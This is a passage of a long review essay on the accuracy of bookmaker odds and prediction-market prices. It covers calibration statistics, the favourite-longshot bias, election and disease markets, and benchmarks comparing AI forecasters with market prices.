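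These differences are tiny for a typical match. The choice of method mattered most at Interwetten, where normalising scored 0.00126 worse per match than the best alternative. That equals the penalty for quoting 50% for an event with a true chance of 52.5%. At Pinnacle the gap was 0.00021, equivalent to quoting 50% when the true chance is 51%. The choice among the other three methods mattered even less.

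They can still decide a close comparison between forecasters. A model that beat Interwetten's normalised odds by 0.001 per match would lose to the same odds converted by the power method. A researcher who claims to have narrowly beaten the odds should therefore check the result against at least one method that allows for the favourite-longshot bias. For a single longshot, the choice of conversion method always matters, as the example shows.

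Goto and colleagues also tested three regressions, and the one-parameter version beat the two more elaborate ones at every bookmaker. Its scores ranged from 1.00239 to 1.00404, but comparing them with those in the table is risky because the two sets probably come from different matches. Setting β to 1 reproduces normalising, so the fitted regression could not do worse than normalising on the matches used to fit it. However, its score for Bet365 was 1.00375, slightly worse than normalising.

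The methods that correct for the bias predicted too few draws, significantly so at several bookmakers, while normalising predicted about the right number. Goto and colleagues infer that the bias is weaker for draws, which agrees with Hegarty and Whelan's finding that draws offer slightly better value. Goto and colleagues propose fitting a separate β for draws. Tennis has no draws but has more extreme underdogs, and Candila and Scognamillo designed another procedure for it in *Estimating the Implied Probabilities in the Tennis Betting Market*.

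A method can also work well for reasons unrelated to its theory. Goto and colleagues justify the equal-confidence method by assuming that bookmakers want the same profit whatever the result, but real bookmakers' records contradict this. The method's good scores are evidence only that it spreads the margin in roughly the right way.

### Lower margins and accuracy

Goto and colleagues found no significant link between a bookmaker's booksum and the accuracy of its odds. They calculated the average booksum and log score for each bookmaker in each season, and the correlation between the two was between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the conversion method. The smallest p-value was 0.41. Higher booksums went with slightly worse scores, as we might expect, because a low margin lets informed bettors profit from smaller errors.

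The test was not very powerful. With only about 60 combinations of bookmaker and season, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.35. Some seasons also have more surprising results than others, which affects every bookmaker's score. Even so, a large advantage for low-margin firms would probably have been visible, and Pinnacle's scores in the table are no better than its retail competitors'. This is what we would expect if retail firms copy sharp prices and add a larger margin.

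In Shin's model, the bookmaker already knows the true probabilities, and insiders affect only how much it charges. The model therefore does not predict that odds become less accurate when insiders leave. Goto and colleagues nevertheless present the result as evidence against the model, arguing that fewer insiders should mean both lower booksums and less accurate odds.

### From opening to closing odds

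Odds become slightly more accurate as an event approaches. Whelan collected odds at different times before 1,120 Premier League matches and 3,669 NBA games over three seasons. The correlation between normalised probabilities and results rose gradually and was still rising in the last hour. Most of the useful information was already in the odds a day or two before the start.

On average, a forecaster who publishes two days before a match is therefore at only a slight disadvantage to the closing odds. The disadvantage could be large in a particular match, for instance if a star player is injured that morning, but averages over thousands of matches mostly reflect those in which nothing important happened in those two days.

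In an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, Bouchard (2019) compared daily opening and closing lines and found that larger relative movements were less accurate on average. He interprets this as an overreaction to news, but lines may also move most before games that are unusually hard to predict. To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether the closing line was more accurate than the opening line in those same games.

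Researchers are not always sure whether their odds are closing odds. Gross and Rebeggiani (2018), in *Chance or Ability?*, obtained closing odds from 14 online bookmakers because, they say, most earlier studies relied on public databases that collected odds at a fixed point in the week. They name Buchdahl's football archive as the main source for those studies, but Hegarty and Whelan describe the odds they took from it as closing odds. If some of those odds were a day or two old, Whelan's results suggest that this would have little effect on measured accuracy. Gross and Rebeggiani concluded from their own closing odds that the market was "surprisingly close to the efficiency benchmark".

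Some researchers judge closing odds by whether anyone can bet against them at a profit, which is a different test from comparing them with results.

### Calibration and the bookmaker's own estimate

The archives support the claim that odds are accurate well, at least for popular sports with many matches. Normalised probabilities are usually within a few percentage points of the win rate, and a simple correction removes much of the remaining error. However, errors that go equally in both directions, like those in the Manifold experiment, would hardly show up.

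An archive of prices and results cannot show what a bookmaker privately believed. Suppose three firms offer decimal odds of 12 on outcomes that win 6.2% of the time. The first knows the true chance and offers poor value on longshots because its customers will accept it. The second believes the chance is 7.8% and adds the same margin to every outcome. The third has no opinion and copies its prices from a competitor. Their archives are identical because all three have the same odds and results.

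Better conversion methods do not solve this problem. A regression fitted to those results would convert odds of 12 into a probability of about 6.2% at all three firms. This is a good forecast in each case, but it matches only one firm's private estimate.

Even if a bookmaker's private estimates were also well calibrated, they could differ from the posted odds. In the earlier example of 200 matches, a bookmaker could post odds based on 60% every time while privately allowing for the striker's injury, and both sets of probabilities would pass the calibration test.

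## Exchange and prediction-market prices compared with outcomes

No bookmaker sets the prices on a prediction market, so researchers comparing those prices with results only have to test whether they were accurate. They can now draw on hundreds of thousands of settled contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket, on subjects from elections to the next day's temperature.

### A million forecasts

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) conducted one of the largest studies, published in PNAS after a preprint called *The knowability of the future*. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Metaculus users, unlike those on the other three, state probabilities instead of trading. The forecasts covered twelve subjects and were made hours to years before the outcome.

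Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, commented, "Can't beat that." But according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of those related to elections.

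The forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. Suppose ten events are each priced at a 30% chance, and three of them happen. If by the last day the prices of those three have risen to 95% and the other seven have fallen to 2%, the prices were well calibrated on both dates, but the later ones are far more useful.

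Decker calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard" for this reason, and prefers to split the Brier score into three parts. Put all forecasts with the same probability pₖ into a group, let nₖ be the size of the group and oₖ the share of its events that happened, and let N and ō be the same quantities for all the forecasts together. Then

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

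The first term, reliability, penalizes poor calibration. The second, resolution, rewards separating events that happen from events that don't. The third depends only on how common the events are. In the ten-event example, reliability is close to zero on both dates, but resolution rises from 0 to 0.21, and the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.001.

### Differences by subject and horizon

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, then fitted this equation to the trades on each subject at each distance from the outcome:

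ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the price and P is the probability that best fits the results. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are the values of b on Kalshi.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
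|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

If a is zero, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 82% when b is 1.83 and about 64% when b is 0.69. Le also estimated the win rates directly, without the equation, and found the same pattern. Contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather.

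Most subjects had higher values of b more than a month before the outcome than in the last day. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that forecasts are calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, because that point can be close to the outcome. For a contract on tomorrow's temperature, it may be less than a day before the result.

The good overall calibration could also hide large errors in politics, because only 3% of the Kalshi contracts in Le's sample were political, while 63% were about sports or cryptocurrency. If political prices were wrong by 12 percentage points on average and all others by one point, the average error per contract would be only 1.3 points.

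Le's other measures show how different calibration and accuracy can be. He weighted these figures by the number of contracts traded.

| Subject | Average gap between price and win rate | Reliability penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11.7 points | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Finance | 1.6 points | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Entertainment | 2.2 points | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.160 |
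| Weather | 1.6 points | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.7 points | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.174 |
| Sports | 0.8 points | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

Political prices had by far the worst calibration but the best Brier score. They separated winners from losers well but were too close to 50%. Sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated but had the worst Brier score, probably because games are hard to predict.

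Researchers at Vanderbilt University used Brier and log scores to assess every political market on Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt in the last five weeks of the 2024 US election campaign. Jack Such of Kalshi replied, in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, that the right test was calibration. In Le's data, Kalshi's political markets do worst on calibration. Such could have made a better objection to the choice of period, since five weeks of one campaign cannot show much about either calibration or accuracy.

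### Many trades, few events

On the evening of the 2024 presidential election, contracts on Donald Trump traded near 62 cents, and they later paid $1. In an archive of trades, each trade at that price counts as a 62% forecast of something that happened, and each purchase of a Kamala Harris contract at 38 cents counts as a longshot that lost. Millions of such trades will make the market look underconfident, even though they all depend on the result of one election.

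The outcomes of separate contracts can also be correlated. Suppose a market correctly gives the same party a 60% chance in each of 50 districts. If the races are independent, the party will probably win between 23 and 37 of them. If one national swing decides them all, it will win all 50 or none, and a researcher who treated the districts as independent would wrongly conclude that the prices were badly off.

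Taking more prices from each contract adds little to a test of accuracy, because all of a contract's prices are compared with the same result. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on Polymarket, analysed 1,875,570 daily prices from 188,509 markets, or about ten prices per market.

When Le treated each event as a single cluster instead of treating every trade as independent, the standard errors were about 50 times larger. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 58.7 million Kalshi trades in the calibration analysis carried roughly as much information as 23,000 independent ones. The political trades came from only about 850 events. After allowing for this clustering, Le estimated that about half of the variation in b across subjects, horizons and trade sizes was noise. Still, b was significantly higher than average for politics and lower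 for weather and entertainment.

Even these corrected figures may be too precise, because they treat different events as independent, and an error in the polls can affect races in many states at once. Le found the same underconfidence on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45 in politics and 1.06 in both sports and cryptocurrency. Traders on the two exchanges were often betting on the same elections, so the Polymarket result is only partly independent evidence. The direction of the political error seems fairly secure, but the estimate of its size could change a lot after a few more elections.

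In Kalshi's political markets, large trades were made at less accurate prices than small ones, with b at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. We would expect the opposite if large traders were better informed. The gap remained when Le allowed for clustering by event, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.80, and the evidence for a similar gap on Polymarket was weak. Decker likewise found no general tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate, although those markets may also cover harder questions.

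### Near-certain contracts

Exchanges often list many outcomes that have almost no chance, such as the twentieth most likely winner of a party's nomination. These contracts are easy to price, and enough of them can hide serious errors in the prices of other contracts.

On a hypothetical platform with 10,000 contracts, 9,000 cost 1 cent and pay out 1% of the time. The other 1,000 cost 30 cents but pay out only 20% of the time, so they are much too expensive.

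| | 9,000 longshots | 1,000 uncertain contracts | All contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Share that pay out | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Average gap | 0 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| Brier score | 0.010 | 0.170 | 0.026 |

The platform has an excellent Brier score and an average error of one point, even though its prices are badly wrong when the outcome is uncertain. A forecasting site with the same errors on only the 1,000 uncertain questions would score 0.170 and look far worse.

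Leaving out extreme prices, as Le did, reduces this problem but creates a smaller one by removing many of the contracts where the cost of waiting has the clearest effect, such as the 96-cent contract against the return of Jesus Christ. Researchers can instead report results separately for each range of prices. They could also compare each market's Brier score with a simple forecast's score on the same question, so that markets get little credit for near-certain contracts.

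### Weather prices

Short-term weather contracts have the opposite error to political ones. In the last hour before a Kalshi weather market closed, b was 0.69, so prices were much too extreme. Le suggests that traders overreact to weather news, for instance by becoming too sure of a storm after one is forecast.

*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) provides some evidence against that explanation, using five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. Kalshi divides the possible temperatures into ranges and sells a contract on each, so the prices together imply a probability distribution. Crosier found that the market did not react to new public forecasts. Between updates, the leading American forecast moved four times as far toward the market as the market moved toward it. Traders may still overreact to other information, such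 as thermometer readings on the day.

The market's temperature forecasts were also more accurate than that public forecast in six of the seven cities. This is compatible with Le's result, because Crosier measured errors in degrees rather than in probabilities. Suppose the market's forecast centres on 84°F, the public forecast is 86°F and the temperature reaches 84°F. The market's forecast was closer, but its probabilities were still too extreme if prices implied an 80% chance of 84°F to 85°F when the true chance was 65%. An electricity company could use the market's single-number forecast of tomorrow's temperature with some confidence, but should be more careful with the market's estimate of the risk of extreme heat.

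### Posting an offer or accepting one

Every trade on an exchange matches a maker, who posted an offer, with a taker, who accepted it. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) compares the two groups using Kalshi's records of who accepted each offer. According to the summary in SportsGameOdds' *Prediction Markets Beat Professional Forecasters*, both groups' purchases show the favourite-longshot bias, but it is stronger for takers. The pattern fits a model in which makers want a modest profit but are slightly too optimistic about their own bets.

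For example, suppose an event has an 8% chance of happening. One maker offers to sell Yes at 10 cents, which is the same as offering to buy No at 90 cents. Another maker likes the longshot and offers to buy Yes at 9 cents. A taker accepts each offer.

| | Cost | Average payout | Average profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker buys Yes from the first maker | 10¢ | 8¢ | −2¢ | −20% |
| First maker gets No | 90¢ | 92¢ | +2¢ | +2.2% |
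| Second maker buys Yes | 9¢ | 8¢ | −1¢ | −11.1% |
| Taker gets No from the second maker | 91¢ | 92¢ | +1¢ | +1.1% |

Both buyers of the longshot lose, but the taker loses more because an impatient buyer pays the higher price. The makers together earn one cent and the takers lose one cent, since gains and losses cancel when there are no fees. The average percentage return is −4.4% for makers and −9.5% for takers. The makers' average is negative because it gives their 9-cent purchase as much weight as their 90-cent one. Makers as a group can therefore make money even when their average return is negative.

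Fees make longshots an even worse purchase. Le gives Kalshi's standard fee as 0.07p(1 − p) dollars per contract before rounding, which is 0.63 cents at a price of either 10 or 90 cents. That is 6.3% of the longshot's price but only 0.7% of the favourite's.

The last traded price depends partly on whether the buyer or the seller was impatient. In the example, it would be 10 cents after the first trade and 9 cents after the second, although nothing had changed. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is usually a steadier estimate because it removes the effect of impatience, but it doesn't remove an error shared by the traders who posted them. Here the midpoint is 9.5 cents, which is still too high.

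### Risk premia, waiting or mistakes?

Waiting costs push prices toward 50%, but they are far too small to explain the underconfidence in politics. A trader who pays 70 cents for a contract with an 82% chance expects to earn about 17% within a week, while a savings account paying 4% a year returns less than 0.1% over the same week. For sports contracts more than a month from the outcome, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 81%. Even if the wait were a full year, allowing for 4% interest would raise the chance implied by that price to no more than 73%.

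A risk premium does not explain the political error either. Traders who knew the favourite had an 82% chance of winning would refuse to pay more than 70 cents only if an extra dollar were worth about half as much to them if the favourite won as if the favourite lost. With logarithmic utility, they would have to be about twice as wealthy if the favourite won, whichever party the favourite belonged to.

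Le suggests that strongly opposed opinions keep political prices close to 50 cents. In Manski's model, this can happen even when the average belief is correct, since traders who stake everything can produce a price of 70 cents when they put the chance at 82% on average. Otherwise, either traders underestimated favourites or favourites were lucky in the elections of this period. Fees averaged only about 1.2 cents per political contract, so an error as large as this one appears to be would have offered informed traders a very large profit. That is a reason to suspect that some of the apparent error is due to luck.

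The errors in short-term weather prices look more like mistakes. Waiting costs would move prices in the opposite direction, and hardly anyone's wealth depends enough on one city's temperature to create a noticeable risk premium.

The overestimates that Dickerson and colleagues found are harder to classify. A contract on an unlikely war may be overpriced because traders pay a risk premium for insurance, or because the contract takes a long time to settle. A risk premium is a less natural explanation for overpriced technology contracts, since a breakthrough would probably make most investors richer, which would lower the price of a contract on it. Long waits for settlement and excessive optimism seem more likely explanations for those contracts.

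Comparing Polymarket with Metaculus could help separate these explanations, because Metaculus forecasters do not tie up money or buy insurance. If both groups overestimated the chance of war by the same amount on the same questions at the same time, a risk premium would be an unlikely cause. If only Polymarket's traders overestimated it, a financial cause would be more likely.

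## Odds compared with models, polls, experts and AI forecasters

To test the claim that no public forecast is better than betting odds, researchers have compared the odds directly with statistical models, tipsters, poll-based election forecasts, disease experts and hundreds of AI systems.

### A fair contest

Both forecasters should predict the same events at the same time and be scored by the same rule. Timing causes the most trouble. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with prices on Manifold, using the last price before each model's training cutoff. The final price would have reflected later news that was unavailable to a model without web access. For markets with no bets before the cutoff, the study used the opening price, which is 50% unless the market's creator chooses otherwise, so beating it proves little.

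Luck also makes these comparisons difficult. An error of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. If the odds correctly imply a 50% chance and a rival forecasts 55%, their scores on any one event will differ by about 0.05, in either direction. A researcher would need about 3,100 such events to have an 80% chance of detecting the rival's error.

### What a losing forecast can add

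A forecast can lose to the odds and still contain information that they lack. Let q be the probability from the odds and r the rival's probability. A simple way to combine them is q + w(r − q), where w is the weight on the rival. The weight that gives the best Brier score is

w = average of (o − q)(r − q) / average of (r − q)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The weight is positive when the rival's disagreements with the odds tend to predict the errors in the odds. If w is zero, the best combination ignores the rival, and statisticians say that the odds encompass it. If w is 1, the rival encompasses the odds. The same algebra shows that the rival's own Brier score is better than that of the odds only if w is above one half.

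In the earlier example of 200 matches, the odds gave every home side a 60% chance, but the true chance was 50% when the striker was injured and 70% when he was fit. A newspaper columnist who reads the injury lists but overreacts might give 35% and 85%. The columnist's expected Brier score is 0.2525, worse than the 0.24 of the odds. But the best combination, with a weight of 0.4 on the column and 0.6 on the odds, gives 50% and 70%, which are exactly right and score 0.23. A reader could therefore use the column to improve on the odds, even though it is less accurate than they are.

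In practice, researchers usually estimate the weights by regressing results on both forecasts. With few events, the estimates are very imprecise.

### Football

Forrest and colleagues' statistical model failed to beat the odds on English football, and the odds improved over the five years they studied. Bookmakers in that period posted their odds up to five days before a match and generally did not change them, according to Reade's *Information and predictability* (2014). The odds therefore had no advantage from late team news, and customers had little chance to correct them before kick-off. Most of their accuracy and improvement probably came from the people who set them. Forrest and colleagues saw their result as a challenge to the usual finding that statistical models predict better than expert judgement.

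Experts who lose nothing by being wrong do less well. Reade compared bookmakers, exchanges and the users of an odds-comparison website on matches in England's top five divisions between 2011 and 2014, and the website's users did worst. These users seem to have picked a winner instead of giving probabilities, which puts them at a disadvantage under some scoring rules. If they all think a team has a 60% chance, they may all pick it, making its share of picks 100%. Newspaper tipsters have a poor record even when researchers only count correct picks. *Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines* (Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams, 2020) cites an earlier study which found that tipsters tended to be right less often than someone who always picked the home team.

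It is less clear whether exchanges predict better than bookmakers. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch reported in 2010 that Betfair was more accurate than eight bookmakers over 5,478 matches, but Reade cites the same paper as evidence that exchanges offer better odds, "although not necessarily in terms of forecast accuracy". The comparison of bookmakers' margins also suggested that odds can give bettors better value without being better forecasts.

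Exact scores are the main exception in football. Reade and colleagues predicted them for all 760 Premier League matches in the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons, using a standard model of how many goals each team will score. The model accounts for the teams' strength, recent form and league position. In a simplified version, if the home side scores 1.5 goals on average, the away side scores 1.1, and each side's goals arrive at random and independently, a 1–1 draw has a 12% chance and a 4–4 draw about a 0.1% chance.

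In the encompassing regressions, the model's probabilities for exact scores were better than those from the odds. The odds overestimated the chance of rare scores like 4–4 relative to common ones like 1–0. The same bookmakers' odds on who would win did not have this bias.

Margins help explain the difference, as they averaged about 12% on exact scores, compared with 4% on results. As calculated earlier, a bettor cannot profitably correct odds that exaggerate an outcome's chance by less than the margin. Even the most common score happens in only about 11% of matches, so a 12% margin leaves bookmakers free to exaggerate the chance of almost any score. Part of the model's advantage may also come from how Reade and colleagues converted the odds to probabilities. They used the simplest form of normalisation, which performs badly when there is a favourite-longshot bias.

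### The 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI systems to search the web and forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before kickoff. They scored normalised betting odds as a fifth set of forecasts.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | 0.469 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.806 |
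| Grok | 0.471 | 0.803 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.473 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.820 |

The odds had the best Brier score, but two of the AI systems had slightly better log scores. The differences among the top three are far too small to rank them after one tournament. The odds may have reflected older information, since those for the 32 knockout matches were opening odds.

The AI systems could look up the odds, so their forecasts were not independent of the market. Claude cited odds in every forecast, ChatGPT in 92% and Gemini in only 12%. Yet the probabilities from all four systems, including Gemini, closely followed the market's, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 for the first-named team's chance of winning. A forecaster that follows the odds this closely will score about as well as they do, even if it knows nothing else about football.

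In their earlier study of the same tournament, Schröder and colleagues also tested models without web access. Web search improved the Brier score by only 0.023, and some of that gain may have come from the models reading odds.

The two studies differ on how hard the tournament was to predict. The odds scored 0.469 in one and 0.498 in the other. That gap is much larger than the one between the odds and the best AI system in either study, and small differences in the odds are unlikely to explain it. The studies may have recorded some results differently, such as those of matches that went to extra time. Comparing an AI system's score from one study with the odds' score from the other would therefore be misleading.

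### The 2024 US elections

Throughout the autumn of 2024, exchanges gave Donald Trump a better chance of winning than the leading poll-based models did. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared their daily forecasts from early October to election day with the results and averaged each forecaster's Brier scores.

| Forecaster | President, national | Seven battleground states | All 56 state and district contests | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
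|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.040 | 0.090 | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | 0.047 | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.046 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The national column is weak evidence that Polymarket was closer to the truth than the models, because it contains 30 days of forecasts but only one result. The best score therefore went to the forecaster most confident of a Trump win. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, while the models stayed close to 50%. If Kamala Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored about 0.35 and the models still about 0.25. A Trump win was only about 1.2 times as likely under Polymarket's forecast as under a forecast of 50%.

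Trump won all seven battleground states, and those results were probably closely linked. The Senate races are a better test because each party won some of them, and Kalshi's advantage over FiveThirtyEight in those races was small.

Crane and Strumpf also describe a fault in Nate Silver's model, Silver Bulletin. It discounted Harris's polling averages after her party's convention to allow for a temporary boost. When the boost didn't come, this adjustment counted her steady polls against her, and Trump's probability drifted up for two weeks and then back down. No market price or competing model moved this way.

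FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored better than Kalshi in 20 of the 24 House districts for which Kalshi had markets. Kalshi opened those markets only six days before the election, and they attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $10.1 million for the Senate races and $47.5 million for the state presidential contests. FiveThirtyEight also scored better on which party would control the House, where Kalshi's market attracted $424,000. These results are consistent with informed traders needing a market large enough to reward their research, but Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from bad luck that week.

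Critics who blamed users for the fact that the exchanges' odds favored Trump were right that those users were unusual. Using trading records that Kalshi supplied, Crane and Strumpf found that 86% of its election traders were male and half were under 30. But most of the money came from Democratic areas, and people who made a single trade put 73% of their stakes on Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was not linked to the politics of their home areas. This supports the theory that a market can be accurate despite biased customers if other people with enough money bet on what they expect to happen.

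### The French trader

Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than Kalshi's over the last month. One trader used several accounts that month to build a position of more than $30 million on Trump, and some observers suspected manipulation. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested this to the Wall Street Journal but retracted it two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

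The trader was a Frenchman who thought the public polls underestimated Trump. He commissioned private polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and took the results as support for betting more.

This is close to the situation Kelly imagined, in which someone with private information bets until the odds change. Anyone who looked at Polymarket could benefit from polling they had never seen, while forecasters who relied on public polls could not. It is hard to say how much the private polls improved the price, because Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of the gap between the exchanges the trader caused, and his win does not prove his method was sound. The case also shows that outsiders can learn little from a large bet, since an informed trader and a manipulator may look the same until one of them explains the bet.

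### Economic data and disease

Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright, which found that Kalshi's prediction markets predicted US inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as the consensus of professional forecasters in a Bloomberg survey.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared prices in 16 Polymarket markets on US flu hospitalisations between January and May 2026 with forecasts from FluSight. FluSight is a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project that collects and combines forecasts from many research groups. Its combined forecast beat the market on all three scoring rules, and most of the individual models beat the market too.

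Dudley and Magdaleno also tested whether adding the market to the combined FluSight forecast improved its accuracy. The best weight on the market was zero under both the Brier and log scores. It was 18% under a third scoring rule, which gives credit for being close to the right number, but the gain in accuracy was negligible. Sixteen weeks of one flu season are too few to rule out a small contribution from the market.

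For measles, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past case numbers beat the market in every month from January to April 2026. Its log score was about 34% better on average. Traders could have run the same method and added whatever else they knew.

The researchers averaged each market's score over the whole time it was open. They argue that this favours the market, because later prices reflect data the experts did not have. But the average also includes the market's earliest prices, some of which may predate the experts' forecasts. It would have been cleaner to compare the two when each expert forecast was due.

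Timing cannot explain the most obvious errors. The flu markets were about the cumulative rate of hospitalisations for the season, which can't fall. Yet in the first market, traders put a combined 7.8% probability on rates below the one already reported. Anyone who noticed could have bet against those outcomes with almost no risk, but a typical week's market attracted only $15,000 to $25,000 in trades, so there was little money to win.

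### AI forecasters that do not see the price

An AI system may beat other forecasters because it draws on broad knowledge of the world, or only because it has access to the market price. Tests that withhold the price measure how well the system forecasts on its own.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.216. This small advantage may be slightly overstated, because some of the models finished training after the first of these questions had been settled. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices, so they did not measure how far the models were behind the market.

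ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, allows a more direct comparison. Half of its questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and INFER, another forecasting site. The institute runs its own set of language models on these questions twice, once with the price in the prompt and once without. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculated how much including the price affected the models' accuracy.

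The benchmark converts average squared error into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + A))

C is the average squared error of market prices on the day the forecasts were due. It was 0.077 in August 2026. A is the forecaster's squared error minus the market price's squared error, averaged over the questions the forecaster answered.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
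|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's models without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Median of human superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the models did barely better than answering 50% every time. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by submitting the price itself as their forecast.

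### Why copying the price scores well

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A system that does no research and copies a price of 3% for an event that does not happen has a squared error of only 0.0009. The price in the prompt is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, but this only raises the average error from 0.077 to 0.084. Copying that price would match or beat 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

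The benchmark subtracts the market's score from each forecaster's, which makes questions of different difficulty comparable but does not reveal which forecasters are copying the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, points out that the subtraction changes every forecaster's score on a question by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same when everyone answers the same questions.

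A very good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market, so a close match with the price does not prove copying either. In July 2026 Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. So high a correlation is suspicious, but it does not show how the model reached its answers.

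### Does any AI system beat the price?

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, and 442 did significantly worse. After allowing for the number of tests, no entry did significantly better. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system, which searches for recent news and combines several models' forecasts, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records).

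Dominus treats both results as stronger than the corrected tests suggest, because others had already singled out these two forecasters. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as its human standard. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

The prices are also a weaker benchmark than a major bookmaker's closing odds, because only one of the four question sources, Polymarket, is a large real-money exchange. A system that beats a mixture of all four would not necessarily beat Polymarket.

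*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* applies an encompassing test to about 371,000 forecasts from 25 rounds of the benchmark, measuring how much the log score improves when a model's forecast is added to the price. The average gain was about 0.001, equivalent to learning that the true chance of an event was 52% after forecasting 50%. The gain did not increase between 2024 and 2026, although the models changed greatly. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, equivalent to learning that the true chance was 71% after forecasting 50%. That figure comes from one round and 56 questions, so the true gain could be much smaller. Specialised systems that do their own research did slightly better than ordinary models, but the difference was not robust.

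Models may add more on some kinds of question. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether company executives would use particular words when presenting their results. A mixture of the market price and a language model's forecast was more accurate than the price alone. The words executives use depend partly on how they have spoken before, and a language model can read far more of their past remarks than most traders would.

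*TimeSeek* (2026) found that models competed best with the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when it was close to 0% or 100%. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. A price of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so a model with useful information can easily improve on it. When a price of 3% is roughly right, a model has almost no room to improve on it, and one that forecasts 15% will score worse on average.

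### Matching people and beating prices

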